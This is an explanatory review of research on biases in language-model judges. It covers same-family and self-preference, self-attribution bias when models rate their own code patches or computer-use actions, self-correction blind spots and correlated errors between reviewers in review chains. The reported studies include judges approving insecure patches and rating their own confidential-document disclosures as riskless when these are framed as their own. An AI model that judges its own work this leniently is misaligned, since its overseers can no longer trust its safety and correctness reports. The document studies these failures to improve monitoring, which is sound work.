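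Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, but Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers significantly lower than the human ratings would predict, mainly on faithfulness.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the two older Claude models, since a judge should recognise its own text more easily than a relative's and usually find it more predictable. The human scores may have missed some of the difference in quality. The raters' agreement on the six qualities, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were better than its human scores showed, the older Claude judges would seem to favour a relative even if they were judging only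 on quality. The same error could make strong models look biased towards themselves and a weak one look biased against itself.

The regression has no term for the model that wrote the answer, so it cannot directly rule out that the results come from a style that all language models rate higher than people do. That explanation is less likely because Spiliopoulou and colleagues found the same general pattern when they repeated the analysis with scores from judges in an outside model family instead of human scores. Controlling for answer length also made almost no difference.

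### Comparing judges on the same answers

Another approach keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. *Who Judges Matters* used four families of models with public weights, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. An answer's support is 1 if the judge chose it in both orders, 0 if the judge rejected it in both, and 0.5 if the verdicts conflicted.

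| Family of the author | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Every family received more support from its own judge than from the other judges, by 6.7 points on average. (The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.) Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading, because the result mostly reflects the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16.0 points more than it gave the rest, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.4 points less, but the other judges agreed that Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Qwen and Yi show the same preference when different judges are compared on the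 same family's answers.

The average difference of 6.7 points slightly overstates how far a judge departs from neutrality, because in a pairwise comparison any gain for the judge's own family is an equal loss for a rival. Suppose each judge adds x points to its own family's chance of winning every comparison. Each of the other three families then loses x in one of its three comparisons, the one against the judge's family, for an average loss of x/3. The measured difference is x + x/3, so 6.7 points corresponds to an x of about 5. A same-family judge would therefore turn an even match into roughly 55 to 45.

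Unstable verdicts, by contrast, lower the estimate. The judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and each of those pairs counts as an even split, which hides any preference the judge had. The average difference on the remaining pairs was 21.1 points, but this figure is hard to interpret because those pairs may differ in other ways and include many more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma.

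Controls for quality, length, general similarity of style and human verdicts did not reduce the effect. On 248 pairs where two human annotators had agreed on a verdict, the same-family coefficient (the increase in the log-odds of support) was 0.370 without the human verdict in the statistical model and 0.382 with it. However, the measure of style does not capture surface features such as lists, formatting and hedging. A Qwen judge that values these in any model's answers would still appear to favour Qwen models if those models use the features more often.

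It is also unclear whether the paper measured only preference for related models or some self-preference too. The paper states that no judge evaluated its own answers, but it tested a larger and a smaller judge from each family and does not specify which size wrote the answers. If models of one size wrote all the answers, the judges of that size were evaluating their own text. The effect was positive for both sizes, so it does not seem to depend on a judge having written the answer.

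### How much familiarity explains

*Who Judges Matters* also recorded how predictable each answer was to the judge. Answers from the judge's family had a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other answers. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2.0 and 4.0.

When the researchers added this measure to their model, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, so the increase in the odds of support from a shared family dropped from about 35% to about 12%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

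The remaining preference could reflect shared standards of quality, recognition of the family's style, or an imperfect measure of familiarity. The log-probabilities used to measure familiarity covered only the first 400 characters of each answer, and controlling for an imprecise measure usually removes too little of familiarity's effect. Differences in quality may also explain part of the fall in the coefficient, since more predictable text may be better.

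Still, familiarity seems to explain these results better than self-recognition does. The preference extends to models other than the judge, and it weakens considerably after adjusting for predictability.

### Shared components and training data

Models from different developers can also be closely related. Developers often build an image-reading model around an existing language model, and may train it on text that another model wrote. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that accept both images and text, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote one caption for each of 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions from the 12 models, once with human-written captions for reference and once without.

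To separate preference from quality, the researchers first put every judge's average scores on the same scale, which removes differences in severity. They then did the same for the scores each author received from the 12 judges, which removes differences in quality as the judges see it. After both steps, a positive score means a judge rated an author's captions higher than the other judges did.

All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions, with and without the references. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most of the other judges scored that caption below their average.

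Four of the models used language models from Alibaba's Qwen family, though Alibaba did not develop all four. Nine of the 12 scores that these four gave each other were positive. That is more than the method would normally produce. Each author model's 12 scores must average zero, and its own score was always positive, so the other 11 averaged less than zero. Among all possible groups of four models, the Qwen-based group had the second-highest number of positive scores. A shared language model may therefore matter even when the developers differ.

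The LLaVA family is this study's closest example of models that learned from a judge's output. Without reference captions, LLaVA-1.5 gave scores of 1.40 to LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 to LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses training data from LLaVA-1.5, as well as the component that connects images to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision's training data included image descriptions generated by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. These models share much else, so the training data may not have caused the preference.

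With 12 judges, none of these scores can exceed about 3.3, however large the gap in the original ratings. InternVL2.5-8B's score of 3.02 for its own captions is close to that maximum, so its rating was unusual compared with the other judges' ratings, but the score does not show how many points the preference added.

A related problem arises when developers use one model both to write training examples and to judge the model trained on them. A developer might have GPT-4o write thousands of answers, train a small model to imitate them, and then ask GPT-4o whether the small model has improved. The small model will probably pick up GPT-4o's phrasing and some of its errors. If GPT-4o gives familiar text higher scores, part of the apparent improvement will come from imitation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. *Who Judges Matters* describes the problem as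 an overlap between the judge and the source of synthetic training data, and distinguishes it from the preference that the paper measured in a fixed panel of judges.

Choosing a judge from another developer does not prevent preference leakage, because the model under evaluation may have been trained on that judge's outputs. Checking for this requires knowing where the model's training data came from, which developers often do not disclose.

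### Unrelated models that behave alike

Judges may also favour models with no known connection to them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong answers, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

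Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement assumes that each model has its actual accuracy but spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, independently of the other model. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with five options, it is

0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 · ¼ = 0.65

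If the models actually agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is 0.14 / 0.35, or 0.40. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also counts partial agreement.

Goel and colleagues calculated the similarity between nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The models then answered the same questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and the judges marked each answer as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, since accurate models resemble strong judges and also deserve high marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending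 on the judge, and was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B.

A judge's preference for related models can reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, a term for recruiters' preference for candidates with skills like their own. But a judge could produce the same pattern without preferring any kind of author. If it solved each question itself and accepted only answers that matched its own, its mark for a model would equal the rate at which the two agreed. Of two equally accurate models, the one that shared more of the judge's mistakes would unfairly get the higher mark.

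This differs from a preference for familiar wording, and it fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that judges again favored their own wrong answers once the styles were alike. The correlations also include pairs of models from the same family, so they do not show how strong the effect is among unrelated models. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

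Another possible example comes from the image-captioning study, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, each rated the other's captions unusually highly. Koyama and colleagues suggest that the two models may have learned similar standards or been trained on some of the same data, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-4o for outsiders to check.

### Weak and null results

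Not every check finds a clear family effect. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 40 traits in models' answers, such as confidence, politeness and use of bold text. A later version of the paper covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because some of the answers came from Gemini models, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same answers and compared the results.

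The two judges could differ for reasons unrelated to family, such as a looser idea of what counts as polite. The researchers therefore used GPT models, which were related to neither judge, as a baseline:

Gemini effect = (Gemini judge − Claude judge, on Gemini models) − (Gemini judge − Claude judge, on GPT models)

A judge that calls answers polite more often in general will raise both bracketed terms equally, so this tendency cancels out. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average effect over all traits was 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude, with each judge favoring its own family.

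These averages are small partly because effects on different traits cancel each other. The list includes opposites such as "more verbose" and "more concise", so a judge that finds its relatives more concise than the other judge does will probably also find them less verbose. The average effect, ignoring direction, was 0.111 for Gemini and 0.073 for Claude. The largest was 0.54, for whether an answer gives conclusions without full reasoning. Findeis and colleagues cannot tell whether a judge favours its family or interprets a trait in a way that happens to match its family's style. Since most of the traits do not measure quality, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a judge would choose a relative's answer as the better one.

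*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct null result. Ten models read research papers and mapped the causes and effects described in them. The judge, DeepSeek v3.2, scored DeepSeek R1's maps no more favourably than those from other model families.

The task may explain this, because it gave the judge less room for preference than an open-ended comparison would. The judge could compare each answer with a human-made map and the source text, and it checked individual causes and links against a detailed rubric. The answers were also lists of causes and effects in a fixed format, with little prose whose style could influence the judge. The check covers only one judge and one related model, so it shows at most that judges don't always prefer models from their own family.

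A detailed rubric does not always remove the preference. *Who Judges Matters* reports that Pombal and colleagues found same-family preference in rubric-based scoring. Their baseline for measuring self-preference includes only models from other families. Including related models would have made the judge's self-preference look smaller if the judge favoured them.

*Play Favorites* found no family bias among Llama judges. This conflicts only weakly with *Who Judges Matters*, where Llama had the smallest effect, at 3.4 points. Most scores in *Play Favorites* fell between 0.90 and 1.0, which leaves little room for a small preference to show. The two studies also used different versions of Llama and different formats.

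### Effect on rankings

A small preference matters most when models have similar scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could differ by as little as 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about the size of the self-bias they measured. Choosing one of the two as the judge could therefore decide which ranks first. They suggest subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores, but this requires independent ratings, and the estimate may not hold for other tasks. In their data, most judges showed more self-bias on open-ended questions than on summaries.

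The average difference of 6.7 points in *Who Judges Matters* is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, where the median gap was 1.09 points. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a leaderboard's win rate comes from comparisons with a fixed baseline model, and a judge's preference would change the order only if it favoured some competing models more than others.

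*Who Judges Matters* also reports that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a panel balanced across the four families and one in which one judge shared a family with a model that wrote one of the answers. A panel consisting only of Gemma differed from the balanced one on 58.3% of outcomes, but Gemma's verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. The choice of judges therefore matters, but these comparisons don't establish how much of the change comes from family preference, because judges also disagree for other reasons.

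Rankings are more stable when the differences between models are large. In the trait study, replacing the Gemini judge with a Claude judge left the order of ten models mostly unchanged. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.83, compared with 0.93 for rankings from repeated samples of the same judge's labels. Findeis and colleagues still recommend using a second judge from another family to check any difference between families on a single trait.

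Combining judges from several families can reduce the influence of any one judge's preferences. Koyama and colleagues combined five of their image judges, with weights chosen to match human ratings. InternVL2.5-8B had a score of 3.03 for its own captions when it judged alone without references, while the panel's score for the same captions was 0.34. The panel agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o alone on one set of captions and somewhat less well on another. Averaging works here because the judges' preferences differ, so it would not remove a preference that all five shared.

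## Judging work presented as one's own

Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to rate an item more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own work. Unlike self-preference, it does not involve a comparison with somebody else's output. In a test of this bias, the judge rates the same item twice, once presented as its own work and once not, so the item's style and quality cannot explain a change in the rating.

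Most of the evidence comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that check whether an AI agent's actions are correct or safe. For example, a coding agent may write a patch (a proposed change to a program) and then be asked in a follow-up whether the patch is ready to use. Developers like this arrangement because it is simple and saves money by reusing computation from earlier in the conversation.

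### Three presentations of one patch

A chat model receives text in the user's messages or in its own earlier replies, and markers in the input distinguish the two. Khullar and colleagues compared three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the judge sees the patch |
|---|---|
| Fresh message (the baseline) | In a user's message that starts a new conversation |
| Same reply | In the reply it is writing, which goes on to give the rating |
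| Following turn | In its own previous reply, after which the user asks for a rating |

They also varied who produced the item. An item is on-policy if the judge generated it and off-policy if another model or a person did. In off-policy tests, they inserted the item into the conversation as if the judge had written it.

The code tasks were based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with test suites. In the correctness task, models wrote patches for problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve, then rated the patches from 0 to 10. The test suites showed which patches worked. In the risk task, the researchers planted misleading comments in the code to induce insecure patches. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those comments, then asked models to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. In the computer-use tasks,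 assistants handled email, links and system messages, some of them fraudulent.

The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven, all from 2024 or 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Telling good patches from bad ones

To measure how well ratings separate working patches from broken ones, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Pick one patch that passed its tests and one that failed, both at random. Then

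AUROC = P(the passing patch has the higher rating) + ½ · P(the ratings are equal)

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a judge that rates every passing patch above every failing one scores 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh message, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it put about 1 in 100 pairs in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error. The AUROC fell to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when GPT-5 gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, and to 0.92 (about 8 in 100) when it gave the rating in the following turn.

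The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing patches. This is worse than being equally lenient towards every patch. Suppose, for example, that a judge rates three passing and three failing patches, and a developer approves everything at or above a cut-off.

| Ratings | Passing patches | Failing patches | AUROC | Cut-off that rejects all failing patches | Passing patches it also rejects |
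|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh message | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 |
| Two points added to every patch | 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 7 | 0 |
| Three points added to one failing patch | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 7 | 0.83 | 8 | 2 |

In the second row, the developer can undo the leniency by raising the cut-off from 5 to 7. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. In the third row, one failing patch is now rated among the passing ones. A cut-off of 5 approves it, and a cut-off high enough to reject it also rejects two passing patches, so no cut-off recovers the original result.

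In one setting, the judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was presented as the judge's own work. Because every patch in the risk task was insecure, each approval was a mistake, but the result cannot show whether the judge became worse at telling safe patches from unsafe ones or just more lenient. Only the correctness task, which included both passing and failing patches, can distinguish the two.

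The near-perfect baseline AUROC of 0.99 on that task may not hold for other judges or for patches by other models. A commenter on *Self-Attribution Bias*, the online post that accompanied the paper, noticed that almost every judge rated GPT-5's patches lower on average than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. This is surprising if the ratings track correctness as closely as the AUROC implies.

The post also reports that judges showed little leniency towards their own patches when these were presented in a fresh message. On this task they had a clear self-attribution bias but hardly any self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was unusually likely to pass its own failed programs in a separate prompt. Averaging over passing and failing patches could hide such an effect.

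### Risk ratings after an action

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail on computer use. It reports that judges gave 65 high-risk actions an average risk rating of 82 out of 100 when they considered each action in isolation. The average fell to 61 when the conversation showed the judge taking the action and the user then asked about it. Asking for the rating in the same reply as the action produced a smaller fall of 15.6 points. For code correctness, asking in the same reply had the larger effect, so neither arrangement consistently produces less bias.

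In a simulation in which an assistant could disclose confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh message, but rated the same disclosure 0 when it was the model's own action. Khullar and colleagues found that such reversals toward leniency were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals the other way. If random variation is equally likely in both directions, it would account for only 10% to 20% of the lenient reversals.

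Two features of the computer-use design could exaggerate the effect. The baseline asks about an action the assistant might take, while the other conditions ask about one it has already taken. A judge could rate these differently even if authorship had no influence. The researchers also excluded cases in which a model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one. The judge may have been most critical in those cases, and excluding them would then make it look more lenient than it was.

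### Why fixed test examples can miss the problem

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples, because they can label the examples in advance and reuse them for every new model. Most or all of these examples are off-policy, meaning that the judge did not write them. On GPT-5's patches, Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as its own. A developer might conclude from this result that follow-up questions are harmless and choose a cut-off based on it. That cut-off could approve many more failures than the test predicted if the judge rated patches it had written itself.

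This comparison uses the same patches but different judges, so a difference in ability between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 could contribute to the gap. That difference probably explains little of the gap, since GPT-5 also scored 0.99 on the same patches in a fresh message. Khullar and colleagues then tested many combinations of judge and author and found that ratings generally rose most when the two were the same model.

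They argue that this rules out a simple effect of prompt wording. If judges read the baseline prompt as a request to be harsher, the ratings should change by a similar amount whoever wrote the patch. Style cannot explain why the same patch gets two different ratings, but the result suggests that it may affect whether a judge treats text in its own turn as something it wrote. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude models normally disowned a word that the researcher had filled in for them, which is consistent with this.

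Fixed examples sometimes show the bias. The 21-point fall in risk ratings came from off-policy actions, which the researchers had written into the conversation. The results for off-policy essays are harder to interpret. Khullar and colleagues write that judges more often rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared as their own, yet when they rank ten models by the change in rating, they describe most as self-critical. The ranking may have the sign reversed.

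A test therefore needs to include items that the judge generated, arranged as the developer plans to present them. Even this may underestimate the problem in long tasks, because the experiments used short conversations, and an agent that has worked on a program for hours may have much more in its context that presents the work as its own. Moving the item to a fresh message removes this cue, and experiments with planted defects test that remedy more directly.

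### Errors in the model's own turn

The position of a text in the conversation also affects whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. The mistakes ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui calls the resulting difference a blind spot and defines it as

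blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 15% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

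These errors were off-policy, but the effect was large. The results probably differ from the patch ratings because the prompts asked for different things. Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, so the judge had to evaluate the work. In Tsui's experiment, the model was not asked to check its reply, so it could finish without doing so. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not start checking.

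Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The change of speaker may not explain all of this small improvement, because the sample contains only errors the model missed the first time, and any second attempt would probably catch a few.

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and in some cases did slightly better on errors in their own replies. Tsui attributes this to training data. In the ordinary training collections, at least half of the examples contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples generated by reasoning models contained many. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

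Reasoning did not help in the same way with ratings. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before it rated the risk of insecure patches, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias. Learning to pause and check may stop a model from continuing past an error without making it stricter when it evaluates. But the ratings result comes from one model and one task, so it does not show that reasoning never helps.

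*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a related effect on whether a model changes its answer. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, then gave it advice supposedly from another model and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice contained no recommendation, the model never changed it.

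Part of this difference is random variation, because a model that cannot see its first answer has to choose again. A visible answer could also anchor the model, whoever gave it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about authorship than the comparisons between judges and authors, but it shows that earlier answers can influence later ones even when the model has no text of its own to judge.

### Stating the author outright

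A prompt can also present work as the judge's own by saying so. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a fresh message and told the judge that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote them. Each judge's average risk ratings were typically within 0.5 points of each other on the 10-point scale. Placing the same patches in the judge's own turn lowered the ratings much more.

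Chae and colleagues found a clear effect of such statements in the second part of their study of story elements. For each of their ten judges, they formed 40 pairs of selections that the judge had rated almost equally without labels. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge then rated each selection separately, both with a prompt that described it as "your own selection" and with one that described it as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

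On the seven-point scale, selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than the same selections labelled as another model's. The true source made no measurable difference. All ten judges showed a gap in this direction, though it arose in different ways. Averaged over the judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points relative to unlabelled ratings, while the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28. Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own but did not reliably change its scores for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 marked down only the work labelled as another model's.

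The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. A gap of 0.43 points is about 7% of a 1-to-7 scale, and 0.5 points is 5% of a 0-to-10 scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.20 points, about 2% of a 1-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues would have counted a difference of that size as small. They compared the effect of labels with the much larger effect of placing work in the judge's own turn, which Chae and colleagues did not test.

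The remaining difference is more likely to come from the task than from the arrangement of the conversation, since both teams put the labelled work in a user's message and asked for a score. With the same ten judges, the label affected scores for research proposals less than scores for story elements. For the proposals, it raised scores for novelty and excitement, had no clear effect on expected effectiveness and lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12 points. A judge may rely more on the label when it has little other evidence, as when it rates the originality of an unwritten story. The patches, by contrast, contained real vulnerabilities that a judge could find in the code. Still, Chae and colleagues did not test any task with verifiable answers, and the proposals differed from the story elements in other ways, including the rating scale.

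The models could also matter, since no judge appears in both studies and Chae and colleagues used newer ones. But newer models do not always favour work labelled as their own. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score four human-written documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Compared with a rival's name, the name of the judge's own family raised the score by an average of 0.05 points for Gemini but lowered it by 0.04 for GPT and 0.10 for Claude. Some effects on individual documents were larger. Claude's own name lowered its score for one document by 0.56 points and raised its score for another by 0.75.

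Popov then tested 90 texts written by models from the same three developers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored unlabeled texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than its general severity and the quality of the writers would predict. Labeling those texts with its own family's name instead of a rival's raised the score by only 0.02 points. Both effects were larger for Gemini, at 0.55 and 0.16 points. Claude scored its own family's texts lower than predicted, and the label had no clear effect on its scores.

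Filenames that contain model names test the labels "own" and "other" only indirectly, because a name also carries a reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini preferred its own text 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% of the time with correct labels. The other judges also marked down texts labelled as Gemini's. The 2024 label swap by Panickssery and colleagues has the same weakness. Chae and colleagues avoided it by naming no model.

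The effect of a label may also depend on how the model receives the document. In an exploratory check with one document, Popov found that adding Claude's name raised Claude's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt. When Claude opened the document as an uploaded file, adding the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. The two runs also used different software and surrounding instructions, so the upload itself may not have caused the difference.

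## The argument against review by the same or a related model

A review chain is an arrangement in which one model's work must pass a check by the same or another model before anyone uses it. Most experiments on self-preference had judges choose between two answers, so it takes several steps to get from their results to advice about review chains. The argument has four premises:

1. Judges over-rate their own work and the work of related models.
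2. This carries over from comparing two texts to approving a single one.
3. It is strongest where the work is bad.
4. A less closely related reviewer would catch more defects.

If all four hold, neither the model that did the work nor a close relative of it should be the only check.

### Over-rating one's own work

The best support for the first premise comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who found that several larger judges favored their own answers more than stand-in answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, all three judges tested also gave their own losing answers 9 to 12 points more than the stand-ins. For related models, the best support is the same-family preference reported in *Who Judges Matters*.

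The most serious objection comes from the same stand-in experiments. Poor judgement on hard questions accounted for most of the unearned preference, and nearly half of the tests showed no significant excess over the stand-ins. The premise therefore holds for some judges on some tasks, and a raw self-preference rate is a poor guide to which ones. On MBPP+ programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had the largest excess of the 11 judges but one of the lowest raw rates, so a developer choosing a reviewer by raw rate would have considered it one of the safest.

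### From choosing to approving

A preference that decides many comparisons may change few approvals. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to its own work on a 10-point scale. In a comparison, this reverses the verdict whenever the rival's answer is better by less than 0.3 points. If the judge instead approves everything that scores at least 7, the bonus changes the decision only for work that deserves between 6.7 and 7.

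On the other hand, a judge comparing two answers can see a better answer than its own, which may expose the faults in its own, as GPT-4o's correct answers seemed to do on MMLU. A reviewer that sees only one piece of work has no better answer to compare it with.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested approval directly, using 37 models with public weights and nine benchmarks that included mathematics, Sudoku and factual knowledge. The reviewing model saw a problem and one proposed solution, reasoned about it, and then wrote "correct" or "incorrect". The solutions came from the reviewer itself, from other models in its family, or from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to approve a larger share of the wrong solutions that came from themselves or their family. They tended to approve a slightly smaller share of the wrong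 solutions from other families.

The second premise predicts this pattern, but the experiment had no stand-ins. A strong model makes mistakes mostly on hard problems, and these may convince any reviewer, while the mistakes of other families include obvious ones by weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues partly controlled for this, GPT-5 still favoured its own failed programs, but Khullar and colleagues saw little leniency towards a judge's own patches when they were presented in a fresh message. The premise has good support for particular judges, but these results do not establish a general rule.

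### Why bad work matters most

The third premise, that the bias especially favours failing work, matters because over-rating good work does little harm in a review chain, where good work should pass anyway. The best support for this premise is the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, which raised the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones.

Part of that difference could be a ceiling effect. A working patch rated 9 out of 10 can gain only one point, while a broken patch rated 3 can gain seven. The judge might then be equally partial to all its work, but this would show only where ratings have room to rise. This matters little to a developer, because a broken patch whose rating rises above the cut-off is accepted whatever the reason.

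A stronger objection is that bad work is concentrated on hard problems, where most reviewers perform poorly. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at solving problems, by 8.2% and 35.4% on average, but also more likely to approve their own wrong solutions. Training may have made the models more partial to their own reasoning, or it may have eliminated the easy mistakes and left those that were harder to detect. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with other models' mistakes that are equally hard to detect, like the comparison that stand-ins provide for pairwise verdicts.

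### Making the author's mistakes

A reviewer can also approve bad work without favouring any model. If it accepts only answers that match its own, as the judges in Goel and colleagues' study may have done, it will approve every wrong answer that repeats its own mistake.

Different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they considered only the questions both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions,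 most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Suppose the reviewer would fail half of the questions that the author fails, and approves only answers that match its own. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time when both fail, the reviewer will approve 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the author's errors. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, it would approve about 17%.

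Kim and colleagues tried this kind of marking on the leaderboard data, using the answers of the most accurate model from each developer as the answer key for every other model. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The overstatement was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own developer, which resembles same-family preference, although no judge read another model's answer. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as a mistake. A weak reviewer that works this way would block some of a stronger author's correct work.

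The 60% figure does not measure how much the models have learned from one another. The baseline of a third assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, but a question with one tempting wrong option would lead even unrelated models to agree. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, because models that all gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. Except where the key is wrong, the cause of a shared error matters little in a review chain, because an error passes if the reviewer makes it too.

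### What two reviewers miss together

Developers may add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same defects. If each reviewer misses a share p of defects and the correlation is φ, then

share missed by both = p² + φ · p(1 − p)

The first term is the share that both would miss if they were independent. The second is the additional share that both miss because they tend to make the same mistakes. For p = 0.20 and φ = 0.39, the total is 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 0.10. If the reviewers are also lenient because they are reviewing their own or a related model's work, p will be higher. With p = 0.30, the total rises to 0.09 + 0.39 × 0.21, or about 0.17.

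| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if correlated at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of defects | 4.0% | 10.2% |
| 30% of defects | 9.0% | 17.2% |

These figures are illustrative, because the miss rates are invented and the correlation comes from a language task that did not involve finding defects. In this example, correlation and leniency have similar effects on the joint miss rate, and each increases the other's effect. Correlation alone raises the rate from 4% to about 10%, leniency alone raises it to 9%, and the two together raise it to 17%.

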